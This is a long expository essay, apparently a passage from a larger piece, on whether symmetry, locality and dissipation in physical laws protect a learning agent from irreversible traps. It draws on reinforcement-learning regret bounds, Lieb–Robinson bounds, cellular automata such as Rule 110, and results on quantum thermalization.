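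Suppose a forager thinks there is a 1% chance that spotted berries are always poisonous, and otherwise expects each one to be poisonous with probability one half, independently of the others. After ten poisonous berries in a row, the forager's probability that spotted berries are always poisonous rises to about 91%. If that probability had started at zero, it would still be zero after ten million poisonous berries.

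To justify a starting probability above zero, Keynes proposed that the variety in the world is limited. He supposed that the countless properties of things fall into a finite number of groups, and that the properties in a group occur together. Any two properties then have some chance of belonging to the same group, in which case one can be a sign of the other. For example, a berry's spots, smell and poison occur together because all three depend on the plant's species. If variety were unlimited, the laws could be the same everywhere and still be useless to a forager, because every berry might fall under a law that applies to nothing else.

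List and Pivato justify assuming symmetry with a version of Occam's razor. They recommend assuming the largest set of symmetries consistent with the evidence, since a more symmetric world is simpler to describe. Experience can contradict such an assumption. If Coulomb's experiment on the force between charged objects gave different results at different times, that would count against the assumption that the law stays the same over time, but thousands of repetitions have supported it.

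This advice seems risky for an agent that may face traps. Each assumed symmetry rules out some histories, and a false symmetry may rule out the history in which the agent dies. List and Pivato's method is guaranteed to keep every possible history only if all the assumed symmetries hold. A learner that has two panels and no evidence that they differ would apparently have to assume that they match.

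### How much data a symmetry saves

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, calculated how much a known symmetry reduces the data a learner needs. They studied kernel ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a smooth function to noisy observations. The error that remains because the learner has only $n$ observations is proportional to

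$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $s$ measures how smooth the function is, and $\mathcal M$ is the space of possible inputs. $G$ is the group of transformations that leave the function's value unchanged. Treating inputs that differ only by such a transformation as the same input gives a smaller space $\mathcal M/G$, with volume $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal M/G)$ and dimension $d$. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also proved that no other method has a better worst-case rate.

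If the group is finite, each observation counts as many times as the group has members. For example, if a function has the same value for an input and its mirror image, 100 observations count as 200. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) had already shown that this gain can approach the size of the group as the data grow. If a result depends on ten ingredients but not on their order, for instance, the group has about 3.6 million members.

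Place and time vary continuously, and a continuous symmetry can also lower the dimension $d$. Suppose the harm done by an action depends on ten quantities, four of which are the coordinates of place and time, and let $s=6$. (To meet the theorem's conditions, we can treat each quantity's range as if it wrapped around like a clock face.) A learner that treats all ten quantities as relevant needs about 316,000 times as much data to reduce its error by a factor of 1,000. If it knows that place and time make no difference, $d$ falls from ten to six, and it needs about 32,000 times as much data for the same reduction.

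These results concern the average error over inputs drawn at random from the whole space. A learner that wants to avoid traps can't draw its experiments at random, since some of them would be fatal. The average error may also be tiny even if the learner is badly wrong about a rare case that kills it.

### From one state to similar ones

A symmetry connects states that are equally dangerous, but a learner needs warnings from states that are less dangerous than the one ahead. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, assume local generalization, which can provide these warnings. It means that an agent can transfer knowledge between similar states, but less reliably as the distance between them, which measures their similarity, grows.

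The usual mathematical form of this idea is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a quantity $f$ can change with distance:

$$|f(s)-f(s')|\le L\cdot \mathrm{dist}(s,s')$$

Suppose you are walking on a frozen lake and know that the load the ice can bear changes by at most 50 kg with each step. You weigh 80 kg, and you test the ice where you are standing and find that it bears 400 kg. You can then take six steps in any direction before testing again, because the ice will still bear at least 100 kg. If the ice gets thinner, you will learn this from your tests before you reach the dangerous part.

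The condition is of little use at the edge of a cliff, where a single step can be fatal, because the constant $L$ would have to be so large that a safe place guaranteed nothing about the next step. The choice of distance also matters, because two mushrooms may look almost the same but differ greatly in their chemistry. A forager who judges similarity by appearance may then transfer the wrong knowledge.

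As Plaut and colleagues note, Ortner and Ryabko used a similar Lipschitz assumption in 2012 for MDPs with infinitely many states, but also assumed that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut and colleagues drop the recovery assumption and instead let the agent ask a mentor what to do. The agent then uses local generalization to apply the answer to similar situations. Earlier methods with a mentor assumed finitely many states, so the agent could eventually ask about each one. In the real world, an agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice, so without some notion of similarity it could never stop asking.

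Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average regret compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. Local generalization alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent in front of two untested buttons, with no similar buttons in its past, has nothing to generalize from. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not immune to this "heaven and hell" problem and rely on the mentor to deal with it.

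Learning from similar states also becomes very slow when there are many ways for states to differ. In an $n$-dimensional space of states, both Plaut and colleagues and Ortner and Ryabko have regret bounds that grow with the number of steps $T$ as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret halves only when $T$ grows by a factor of $2^{2n+2}$, which is about 4 million for ten dimensions and 16,000 for six. Translation invariance can also help by reducing the number of dimensions. If place and time make no difference in themselves, the agent can leave them out when it judges similarity, so a state that is far away or long past can still count as close.

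### The same laws in new circumstances

Translation invariance applies to laws, not to circumstances. Wigner stressed that all laws of nature are conditional. They let us predict some future events from the present state of the world, but they give no information about that state itself, such as whether the Earth exists. He concluded that we can use them for prediction only in exceptional cases, when we know all the relevant facts about the present. Machines are the best example, because their designers arrange those facts.

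We may know the circumstances but not the law that applies to them. Someone who has only handled water between 5 and 90 degrees Celsius will have found, in every place and every year, that it shrinks as it cools. On the first freezing night, the water in their pipes expands by about 9% as it turns to ice, and the pipes burst. The laws have not changed, but the earlier observations fitted two rules equally well, one that water always shrinks as it cools and another that it shrinks only until it is nearly frozen. Both rules are the same at every place and time, so translation invariance gives no reason to prefer either.

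In button world X, panels of this design might always have heaven behind button A, and in button world Y, always behind button B. Kosoy had asked what sort of assumption would rule out one of these worlds. Translation invariance doesn't, because both can be perfectly uniform. It does let a learner find out which world it is in, provided that a relevant and harmless case is available. Kosoy later suggested a stronger assumption, that many functions in nature are analytic, which would let a learner extrapolate from a limited region.

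Circumstances that are new to one learner may still have occurred elsewhere. Kosoy gave the example of early experiments with electricity, and argued that scientists at the time may not have understood enough physics to know that these wouldn't destroy the world. Lightning was some evidence that the experiments were safe, because it follows the same laws and had been producing far larger discharges for ages. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if lightning had destroyed the Earth, nobody would have been there to observe it. Evidence from other planets would not have this problem.

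### Why reversible laws don't provide a way back

The basic laws of physics permit processes to run backwards, with a slight exception in the weak nuclear force. In principle, a glass that falls and breaks could reassemble itself and jump back onto the table. This doesn't imply that an agent can undo every action, so traps may still exist.

But the laws may permit a process that no agent can bring about. List and Pivato explain that time reversal in classical mechanics reverses the momentum of every particle as well as the direction of time. To make the glass reassemble itself, someone would have to reverse the motion of every molecule in the fragments, the floor and the surrounding air with extreme precision, which no agent can do. Reversible laws also don't imply that things return to where they started by themselves. For example, a ball that rolls along an endless frictionless floor obeys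 reversible laws and never returns. The larger-scale laws of heat and diffusion aren't symmetric under time reversal, which has to do with the rise of entropy.

In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that an isolated mechanical system with a fixed energy, in a limited space, will eventually return arbitrarily close to its starting state, for almost every starting state. The result depends on the limited range of possible states and on the laws of mechanics never shrinking the volume of a set of states. It doesn't depend on time-reversal symmetry.

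The problem is how long this takes. Suppose 100 gas molecules start in the left half of a box 10 cm wide and then spread out. At 500 metres per second a molecule crosses the box in about 0.0002 seconds, so as a rough estimate we can treat the gas as if it took up a new random arrangement that often. The chance of finding all the molecules on the left is then $2^{-100}$ each time, and the average wait is

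$$2^{100}\times 0.0002\ \text{s}\approx 2.5\times10^{26}\ \text{s}\approx 8\times10^{18}\ \text{years}$$

This is almost 600 million times the age of the universe. With ten molecules, the wait would be a fifth of a second. With the roughly $2.5\times10^{19}$ molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, the number of years would have more than seven billion billion digits.

These figures are for a loose return, in which each molecule can be anywhere in the left half. If we divide the box into 1,000 cells and require each of the 100 molecules to return to the cell it started in, the chance is $10^{-300}$ for each arrangement, even if we ignore the molecules' speeds. A mistake that takes this long to undo is permanent for any agent that cares about timescales as long as a lifetime, or even the age of the universe.

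Such a return wouldn't help a learner even if it came quickly. The agent is part of the physical world, so if everything returned to its earlier state, the agent's memory would too. It would then know as little as it did before its mistake, and would probably repeat it. To benefit from a second chance, an agent has to recover what it lost while keeping its memory of the mistake.

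## Causes that act only on their surroundings

The second item on the 2018 list is that physical laws are local, so what happens at a place depends directly only on what is close by. The simplest worlds of this kind are cellular automata. One of them, Rule 110, is a long row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, which all update at once at every step. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right contains a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours contain a 1. Otherwise the cell stays the same.

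If someone changes one cell, then one step later only that cell and its two neighbours can differ from what they would otherwise have been, because no other cell's next state depends on the changed cell. After $t$ steps, the difference can have reached at most $2t+1$ cells. In a row of a million cells, a change made 100 steps ago has therefore left at least 999,799 unaffected.

Locality can help a learner by limiting how far the damage from a mistake can spread in a given time. It also reduces how much there is to learn. These benefits are separate, and neither guarantees that a mistake can be repaired.

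### Speed limits in physics

In relativity, the speed of light $c$ plays the role of one cell per step. An event can affect another a distance $\Delta r$ away and a time $\Delta t$ later only if $\Delta r\le c\,\Delta t$. The events it can affect form its light cone. Nothing we do on Earth today can affect the nearest star other than the Sun for about four years.

Even quantum entanglement passes no information between distant observers when they measure their particles, as Chen, Lucas and Yin (2023) explain in *Speed limits and locality in many-body quantum dynamics*. If Alice and Bob share a suitable pair of entangled particles and Alice measures hers, she immediately knows what Bob will find, however far away he is. But they find out that their results agree only when one of them sends the other an ordinary signal, which travels no faster than light.

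Most influences travel much more slowly. Sound in air moves at about a millionth of the speed of light, and the speed limit for information in a typical solid is between a thousandth and a hundredth of it. In 1972 Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved that such a limit exists for quantum systems on a lattice, an arrangement of small parts like the atoms in a crystal. Nachtergaele and Sims (2011), in *Much Ado About Something*, give a general form of their bound:

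$$\big\|[\tau_t(A),B]\big\|\le 2\,\|A\|\,\|B\|\,C\,e^{-\mu\,(d(X,Y)-v|t|)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are measurable quantities in two separate regions $X$ and $Y$, and $\tau_t(A)$ is $A$ after the system has evolved for a time $t$. The square brackets denote the commutator, the difference between applying the two quantities in one order and in the other, and the double bars denote its size. The commutator is zero if acting in one region makes no difference to a measurement in the other. The distance between the regions is $d(X,Y)$. The speed $v$, called the Lieb–Robinson velocity, depends on the strength and range of the interactions, and $\mu$ depends on how fast they weaken with distance. $C$ depends on the size of the smaller region, but not on the size of the whole system.

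The bound allows a strong influence up to a front at distance $v|t|$ and shrinks exponentially beyond it. If $\mu=1$ and we count distance in lattice sites, the bound 20 sites past the front is about two billionths of its value at the front. A tiny influence may still reach past the front, because the theory isn't relativistic. *Lieb-Robinson Bounds and Quasi-locality for the Dynamics of Many-Body Quantum Systems* (2010) uses the term "quasi-locality" for this approximate light cone.

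Chen and colleagues illustrate the bound with two people, Alice and Bob, at different sites. Alice either flips the spin of one particle or leaves it alone. After a while, her choice may have put the whole system in a drastically different state, but as long as Bob is well outside the front, he cannot tell from any measurement at his site whether she flipped the spin.

This form of the bound requires interactions that weaken exponentially with distance. The force between charged particles weakens more slowly, so theorists have had to work out other bounds for such systems.

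### How far a mistake can spread

A limit on how fast damage spreads delays the damage but doesn't stop it. In one cellular automaton, a cell becomes a 1 if it or either neighbour contains a 1. If 1 stands for death, a single 1 eventually kills every cell in the row, even though the rule is local and the same everywhere. This example shows that locality alone isn't enough for effective reversibility for humanity as a whole, though Kosoy had interpreted locality as a special case of it.

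The speed of light offers no protection on Earth, since light could cross the planet's diameter in about 0.04 seconds. Slower limits are more useful. A disturbance travelling through the air at the speed of sound takes about 16 hours to reach the opposite side of the globe.

Such a delay is useful because damage has to pass through the space in between, where people can block it. A firebreak works only because fire can't reach a distant forest without crossing that space. But people need a warning to react in time, and a warning can't travel faster than light either. Nobody could see damage coming if it travelled at the speed of light, but most damage travels far more slowly than a phone call.

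*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) includes an epidemic among its examples of local interaction. Each person is either healthy or infected, and a healthy person with $k$ infected contacts stays healthy for the next step with probability $(1-\beta)^k$. If $\beta=0.1$ and three contacts are infected, that probability is about 73%. Protective measures such as vaccination reduce $\beta$ but have a cost. Someone ten contacts away from the first case can't catch the disease before the tenth step, which leaves time for these measures.

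*The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist Herbert Simon, shows how much limiting damage can matter. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts, and customers keep interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora first makes stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and so on, so an interruption destroys only the unit he is working on. If both have a 1% chance of being interrupted at each step, Hora needs about 1,200 steps on average to finish a watch and Tempus about 2.3 million.

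Containment doesn't help the agent at the centre of the accident. It may turn a trap for a whole group into a trap for one member, as when one forager dies of a poisonous plant and the others don't. The survivors can learn from the accident only if news of it reaches them, and sometimes the isolation that protects them also keeps the news away. If an entire village on a remote island dies of a new food, the people on the next island may be safe, but they don't learn that the food is deadly.

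### Learning about one thing at a time

Experiments also depend on locality. In his 1948 essay *Quantum Mechanics and Reality*, Albert Einstein argued that physicists could hardly formulate or test laws unless they could treat things in different places as existing independently. He also required that an outside influence on one thing have no direct effect on another far away. If this condition failed completely, no system would be even approximately isolated, and physicists could not test laws in the usual sense.

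Einstein was criticising quantum mechanics, in which entangled particles don't have fully independent states. Experimenters can still test laws because nothing Alice does to her particle changes how often Bob gets each result when measuring his. They need this kind of independence more than they need the particles to have independent states.

The previous section noted Wigner's point that no general principle determines which conditions are irrelevant to an experiment. Locality does make conditions that are far enough away irrelevant until their influence has had time to arrive. A forager who tests a berry needn't know what is happening on Mars. But locality doesn't determine whether the berry's colour or the forager's age matters.

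Bertrand Russell made assumptions of this kind explicit in *Human Knowledge* (1948), where he listed five postulates that he thought scientific inference needs and experience alone can't establish. One is that causes don't act at a distance, so any cause is linked to a distant effect by a chain of adjacent events. Another is that there are often separable causal lines, series of events in which we can infer something about the rest from a few members. For example, we can follow a thrown ball without keeping track of everything around it. Russell thought that animals acquire expectations that fit these postulates as they adapt to their environment. This resembles the suggestion in the 2018 exchange that evolution supplied our priors, but Russell also described what such priors would have to contain.

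### Counting what there is to learn

Suppose a world consists of 20 components arranged in a ring, each with 10 possible states. The world then has $10^{20}$ possible states. If any component can depend on all the others in any way, a learner has to find out separately what follows each state of the world. Even at a billion new states per second, this would take over 3,000 years.

Now suppose that a component's next state depends only on its own present state and those of its two neighbours. There are $10^3=1{,}000$ combinations of three states, so a table with 1,000 rows describes each component, and 20 such tables describe the whole world. If the law is also the same at every place, all the components share one table. The learner then needs to know 1,000 rows instead of $10^{20}$, and every step gives it 20 observations for the same table. (If the law only gives probabilities, the learner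 has to see each row many times.)

Locality helps a learner predict traps that are new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has watched fire pass through an open door and stop at a closed one can predict that a fire will burn down a building with all its doors open. They have never seen this joint state, but they have seen every row of the table needed to predict it. Locality doesn't make a trap easier to predict if the trap depends on an unfamiliar row, such as the one for pressing button A when nobody has ever pressed it.

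Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, turned this saving into regret bounds. An MDP is factored if the probability of its next state is a product of separate probabilities for each component, each of which depends on only a few components or actions. Their example is a production line in which a machine can affect only the machines next to it within a single step. For $m$ similar components with $K$ states each, whose tables have $J$ rows, the regret after $T$ steps is at most of the order of

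$$\tau\,m\sqrt{J\,K\,T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\tau$ is the number of steps in an episode. Without the structure, any algorithm has a regret of at least the order of $\sqrt{SAT}$ in some MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions. For the ring of 20 components, if we ignore constants, logarithms, the episode length and the number of actions, the factor in front of $\sqrt T$ drops from 10 billion to 2,000. The learner would reach the same average regret in roughly one 25-trillionth of the time.

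The result assumes that the learner knows beforehand which components affect which. It also assumes that the learner has a method for calculating a good policy from the tables, and this calculation can take exponentially long even when the tables are short.

Locality greatly reduces the number of experiments a learner needs, but a single experiment can still be fatal. For traps, the most important assumption in Osband and Van Roy's analysis is that the world restarts after each episode, so an agent that breaks a machine gets a working production line again $\tau$ steps later. They note that one of their two algorithms would also work without restarts, but its general bound contains the diameter, which is infinite if the agent can't get back from some state.

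Locality also limits how much of the present state a learner has to know. Chen and colleagues show that to predict a measurement at one site a time $t$ from now, with error at most $\varepsilon$, it is enough to simulate the sites within a distance of

$$L=vt+\frac1\mu\log\frac{c}{\varepsilon\mu v}$$

where $c$ is now a constant from the Lieb–Robinson bound instead of the speed of light. If $vt$ is 10 sites, $\mu=1$ and $c/(\mu v)=1$, an error of one in a million requires 24 sites in each direction, and it makes no difference whether the whole system has a thousand sites or a trillion. However, the work can grow exponentially with the number of sites in this region, so predictions far into the future may still be impractical.

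### Does influence weaken with distance?

In many practical problems, influence that has travelled a long way also becomes weaker. Qu, Wierman and Li study networks of agents in which each agent's next state depends on its own action and on the present states of itself and its neighbours. Let $Q_i$ be the total discounted reward that agent $i$ can expect under the current policy. Their main tool is the exponential decay property:

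$$\big|Q_i(z_{\text{near}},z_{\text{far}})-Q_i(z_{\text{near}},z'_{\text{far}})\big|\le c\,\rho^{\kappa+1}$$

Here $z_{\text{near}}$ stands for the states and actions of all agents within $\kappa$ links of agent $i$, and $z_{\text{far}}$ and $z'_{\text{far}}$ are two possible sets of states and actions for the other agents. The constant $\rho$ is less than 1, so distant agents matter less as $\kappa$ grows, and an algorithm can then ignore them. Qu and colleagues propose one that gets within order $\rho^{\kappa+1}$ of a stationary point, a policy that small adjustments don't improve but that may not be the best overall. Its complexity depends on the number of states in the neighbourhood of $\kappa$ links, not on the size of the whole network.

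In this setting the property follows from discounting, although it sounds like a fact about the world. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves that it always holds with $\rho=\gamma$ if rewards are bounded and each agent acts only on its own state and those of its neighbours. A distant influence takes many steps to reach an agent, and discounting gives little weight to effects that arrive so late. This is true even in the automaton where death spreads at full speed.

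The distance beyond which an agent can ignore something therefore grows with the agent's patience. The bound falls to 1% of the largest possible total reward at about 44 links when $\gamma=0.9$, but only at about 4,600 links when $\gamma=0.999$. This kind of decay is nearly useless for patient agents, to whom traps matter most.

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that don't discount future rewards. The property can fail for such agents, because networks with purely local interactions can encode problems such as 3-SAT, where the task is to find true or false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three statements. No known method solves all such problems quickly.

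They show that the property does hold if the interactions are weak enough. Let $C_{ij}$ be the largest change that a different present state of agent $j$ can make to the probabilities for agent $i$'s next state. For $j=i$, it also covers changes in agent $i$'s own action. The requirement is that

$$\sum_j C_{ij}\le\rho<1$$

for every agent $i$. If an agent's own state and action count for at most 0.3 and each of two neighbours for at most 0.2, then $\rho=0.7$, and the bound falls to 1% of its full size within 13 links, no matter how patient the agents are.

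But this condition also excludes traps. For example, a machine might run forever if handled carefully, but stay broken once it breaks. Under careful handling, its present state completely determines whether it will be working at the next step, so $C_{ii}=1$ and the condition fails. Like a finite diameter, the condition therefore makes learning possible partly by ruling out permanent damage.

Simon described a less demanding pattern, near-decomposability, in which the parts of a system interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The temperature evens out within each room in a few hours, but takes days to do so across the building. Over a few hours one can study a room almost as if the others didn't exist, and over several days one needs to know only each room's average temperature.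 List and Pivato suggest treating the remaining outside influences as an extra source of randomness in the part under study.

Simon also suspected that complex systems without such a structure might exist but largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, the success of science in studying parts separately is weaker evidence that the world is separable than it seems, because people have mostly succeeded where it is. *Matthias Dellago's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, raises the similar possibility that we may find ourselves in a local universe because intelligence would hardly develop in any other. This might explain why learners find local laws, but it wouldn't protect them from traps that those laws permit.

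### Large quantum systems from few samples

Some of the largest reductions in the data a learner needs come from quantum physics. The ground state of a system is its state of lowest energy. Nachtergaele and Sims report that if the gap between this energy and the next one is large enough, a small local change to the system alters the ground state only near the change. To predict something at one place, a learner then mainly needs to know the forces around it.

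*Improved machine learning algorithm for predicting ground state properties* (Lewis, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to predict the properties of a system of $n$ particles after training on other systems in the same phase of matter. The number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so for a given accuracy, going from 100 particles to 10,000 roughly doubles it. *Predicting Ground State Properties* (Wanner, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) removes this growth, so the number no longer depends on $n$. For systems whose ends join up, like the ring of components, *Accurate learning of equivariant quantum systems from a single ground state* (Šmíd and Bondesan, 2024) shows that one example can be enough if the system is very large, because the system contains many places where the same law applies, and each serves as a separate observation.

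In these studies the learner only receives data about systems at rest and takes no actions, so it can't destroy anything. Lewis and colleagues also assume that the energy gap stays open for all the systems. Their guarantee concerns the average error over systems like those in the training data, so it has the same weakness in rare cases as the results on symmetry. It also doesn't apply outside the phase, where matter may behave quite differently.

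### A two-button panel made of local parts

In *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* (2004), Matthew Cook proved that a row of cells following Rule 110 can run any program, given the right starting pattern. This seriously undermines the hope that locality and symmetry exclude traps, because the two-button panel is a very short program.

We build the panel from a few cells of the row. The learner's action sets the value of one cell, and the learner reads its observations and rewards from the others. The rest of the row contains a computer that runs the panel and delivers the rewards. A part of the starting pattern that the learner can't see determines which button leads to heaven. Worlds X and Y have the same local law and differ only in this part, and the learner still loses at least 1 per step in one of them.

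The class of all worlds that obey Rule 110 is therefore not learnable, even by a learner that knows the rule perfectly. Such a learner still does not know the world's circumstances, which Wigner distinguished from its laws.

Requiring the law to be reversible doesn't help either. In *Physics-like Models of Computation* (1984), Norman Margolus described an automaton in which the 1s move and collide like billiard balls. Its rule is local, the same everywhere and reversible, and the automaton too can carry out any computation. As with the gas molecules in the box, a return to the starting pattern may take too long to be useful.

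The argument shows that traps can exist despite these symmetries and locality, but not that they are common. A panel with a working computer inside needs a very precise arrangement of cells. If 1,000 cells each had to be in the right state, a random starting pattern would have a one in $10^{301}$ chance of containing the panel at any given place. Even if a billion billion arrangements worked equally well, the chance would be one in $10^{283}$. If we find such a machine, somebody probably built it, as the fourth item on the 2018 list suggests.

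But many traps arise without any machinery. In the automaton where death spreads, every 1 is deadly, and a random pattern is full of 1s. Cliffs and poisonous berries also exist without a designer. Traps can be rare or common under a local law, depending on the particular law and the circumstances in which it operates.

Locality makes some traps easier to recognise. Worlds X and Y must differ in some physical detail, and a chain of causes must run from the button through the panel to the button's effect. Someone who can open the panel may be able to trace the wires. If causes could act at any distance, the relevant difference might be anywhere in the universe.

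No method can determine for every starting pattern whether a button will eventually lead to hell. Rule 110 can run any program, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine for every other program whether it will stop. But only the 1,000 cells on either side can affect the learner's cell within the next 1,000 steps, so a learner that knows the rule and the contents of those cells can calculate, before pressing either button, what each would do in that time. If the panel is sealed and the deadline is a minute away, the learner doesn't know what those cells contain, and its chances are no better than before.

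## Effects that fade

According to the third item on the 2018 list, the predictable effects of a local action usually stay local, and most effects dissipate after a while, for example into heat. A cup of hot coffee left in a small room warms the air by about one degree. The warmth then leaks out through the walls, and by the next day nobody could tell from the air whether the coffee had been there.

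If the effects of every bad action disappeared like this, there would be no traps. But the claim covers only predictable effects, so an action may still change the distant future a great deal in ways nobody could have foreseen. *Consequentialism and the Unforeseeable Future* (Norcross, 1990) quotes a stronger assumption made in ethics by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, that we can usually ignore very remote consequences because they shrink to nothing "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". Smart wanted this postulate because we usually don't know what the remote consequences are, but not knowing them is no evidence that they are small.

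### How the past becomes unrecognisable

Suppose a yes-or-no message passes along a line of people, each of whom mishears it with probability 5%. The first person has the right message with probability 95%, and the fiftieth with probability about 50.3%, hardly better than a coin toss.

Mathematicians call this kind of forgetting mixing. Let $P^t(x,\cdot)$ be the probabilities of all possible states $t$ steps after the process starts in state $x$. In the simplest case, a process mixes at rate $\lambda<1$ if, for any two starting states $x$ and $y$,

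$$\big\|P^t(x,\cdot)-P^t(y,\cdot)\big\|\le\lambda^t$$

The double bars here denote the largest difference in any event's probability between the two starts. In the message example, $\lambda=0.9$, so after 50 steps the difference is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

If the world mixes in this way whenever the agent follows its best policy, a patient agent faces no traps. With rewards between −1 and +1, the expected rewards after a good start and a bad start differ by at most $2\lambda^t$ at step $t$. The differences add up to at most $2/(1-\lambda)$, which is 20 units for $\lambda=0.9$, however long the agent lives. With $\lambda=0.999$, the limit is 2,000 units, so slow mixing is of little use to an agent with only 1,000 steps ahead of it. The two-button panel doesn't mix at all, since heaven and hell are as different after a million steps as after one. (Hell did satisfy the mixing condition that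 Ryabko and Hutter used, but their condition concerns the rewards within one history and doesn't compare different starts.)

The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, describes the same loss in bits. Let $A$ be an action and $X_t$ the state of the world $t$ steps later. If each state depends only on the one before it and on chance, then

$$I(A;X_{t+1})\le I(A;X_t)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the state reveals about the action. If the original message is equally likely to be yes or no, the first person's version carries about 0.71 bits of information about it, the tenth person's about 0.09 and the fiftieth person's about 0.00002. No amount of cleverness at the end of the line can restore the rest.

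However, the inequality allows the information to stay the same forever. This happens in a world with reversible laws, because the exact state at any time determines all the earlier ones. Information about an action is then unavailable only to observers who can't see the exact state, a group that includes all real agents.

The inequality also applies to the complete state of the world, but an agent sees only part of it. A poisoned meal may cause no symptoms on the first day and kill a month later. Information about the meal was already in the body, but it only gradually reached the part the victim could observe. So when an agent sees no remaining effects, they may have faded or may persist where the agent can't observe them.

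### The butterfly effect

The weather seems to be a counterexample, since tiny disturbances in the air grow instead of fading. In *Predictability*, a talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas, the meteorologist Lorenz (1972) explained that nobody can test this directly, because once we disturb the real atmosphere, we can't find out what it would have done otherwise. Researchers instead run two computer simulations from slightly different starting conditions and compare them.

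In such simulations, small errors in the broad weather pattern double in about three days. Errors in fine details, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less, and after a day or so they cause noticeable errors in the broad pattern. An error of one part in a million needs about 20 doublings to reach full size. That takes two months at one doubling every three days, but less than a day at one doubling an hour.

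The commenter who drew up the 2018 list nevertheless counted the butterfly effect in favour of dissipation. Suppose a town has a one in 1,000 chance of being hit by a tornado next year. Waving your arm today may well determine whether the tornado comes, but nobody can work out whether waving would bring it or prevent it. The chance you should assign is therefore one in 1,000 whether or not you wave, and the expected value is the same, so you can ignore the effect on the tornado when choosing an action.

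This argument depends on what we compare the agent with. An agent that knew the position of every molecule could predict the tornado and choose the right movement, and every other agent would have high regret compared with it. As in Kosoy's example of a fair coin inside the environment, the regret disappears only if we treat the weather as truly random instead of unpredictable because of the agent's ignorance. That seems reasonable for agents with limited senses and computing power, since none of them could do better, but it doesn't protect the town from the tornado.

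The argument also holds when unpredictable effects are large, as long as the action leaves the probabilities of the outcomes unchanged. Lorenz proposed that a flap of a butterfly's wings can prevent a tornado as easily as cause one, and that over the years such minuscule disturbances may change the order in which tornadoes occur but not how often they occur.

Larger interventions can change how often such events happen, even if each one remains unpredictable. Suppose a change in the climate doubled the town's tornado risk to two in 1,000 per year. Nobody could attribute any particular tornado to the change, and the town would need thousands of years of records to detect the increase. Someone who understood the climate could still predict the lasting harm on average, but an agent that treats everything chaotic as noise would miss it.

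Philosophers have a similar dispute about whether unforeseeable consequences cancel out. Consequentialism holds that only consequences make actions right or wrong, and James Lenman objected that we are almost entirely clueless about what they will be. Hilary Greaves replied that in simple cases, though not in complex ones, we can treat the unforeseeable effects as equally likely to favour either option. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. Even if the distinction is sound, an agent can use it only if it can tell which kind of case it is in. Waving an arm looks like a simple case, but releasing a new chemical probably isn't, because it may have systematic effects whose direction nobody knows yet.

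### Do local and uniform laws make effects fade?

Locality and translation invariance don't imply dissipation. Suppose every cell in a row copies its left neighbour at each step. This law is local, reversible and the same everywhere, but a change to one cell moves one place to the right at every step and never fades.

Most real materials do behave differently from this row. They thermalize, which means that they settle into a state that looks like thermal equilibrium. Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi (2025), in *Quantum thermalization must occur in translation-invariant systems at high temperature*, define this by what an observer can measure in a small region. If $\psi(t)$ is the state of $N$ quantum particles at time $t$, and $O$ is any quantity measurable in the region (scaled so that its size is at most 1), the requirement is that at typical late times

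$$\big|\langle\psi(t)|O|\psi(t)\rangle-\mathrm{tr}(g_\beta\,O)\big|\le\varepsilon(N)$$

The first term is the expected result in the actual state, and the second is the expected result in $g_\beta$, the equilibrium state with the same total energy. The allowed error $\varepsilon(N)$ must go to zero as $N$ grows. The complete state retains all its information because the laws are reversible, but a local observer can no longer tell it from equilibrium.

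Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi proved that this happens in regular grids of two-state particles with local, translation-invariant interactions, provided the temperature is high enough and no two gaps between energy levels are exactly equal. The theorem applies to typical members of a large family of easily prepared starting states, and the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. This is good evidence that dissipation is normal under such laws. But their upper bound on the time this takes probably grows exponentially with $N$, and some translation-invariant systems really are that slow, so the effects of a mistake may fade too late to help the agent.

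There is also no general way to find out whether a given system will thermalize. *Undecidability in quantum thermalization* (Shiraishi and Matsumoto, 2021) considers a ring of quantum sites in which every neighbouring pair interacts in the same way and all the sites but one start in the same state. It shows that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every interaction of this kind, whether the long-run average of a given quantity ends up close to its equilibrium value or clearly away from it as the ring gets larger and larger.

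Their proof builds a computer into the ring. One part of it reads a program from the statistics of the starting state, and another part runs the program. If the program stops, a third part starts changing the state of the remaining sites, which make up most of the ring. Shiraishi and Matsumoto chose the new state so that the average moves to its equilibrium value. The ring therefore thermalizes if and only if the program stops, so Turing's result applies here too. Simulating larger and larger rings doesn't determine whether they thermalize either, because no computable size is large enough in every case.

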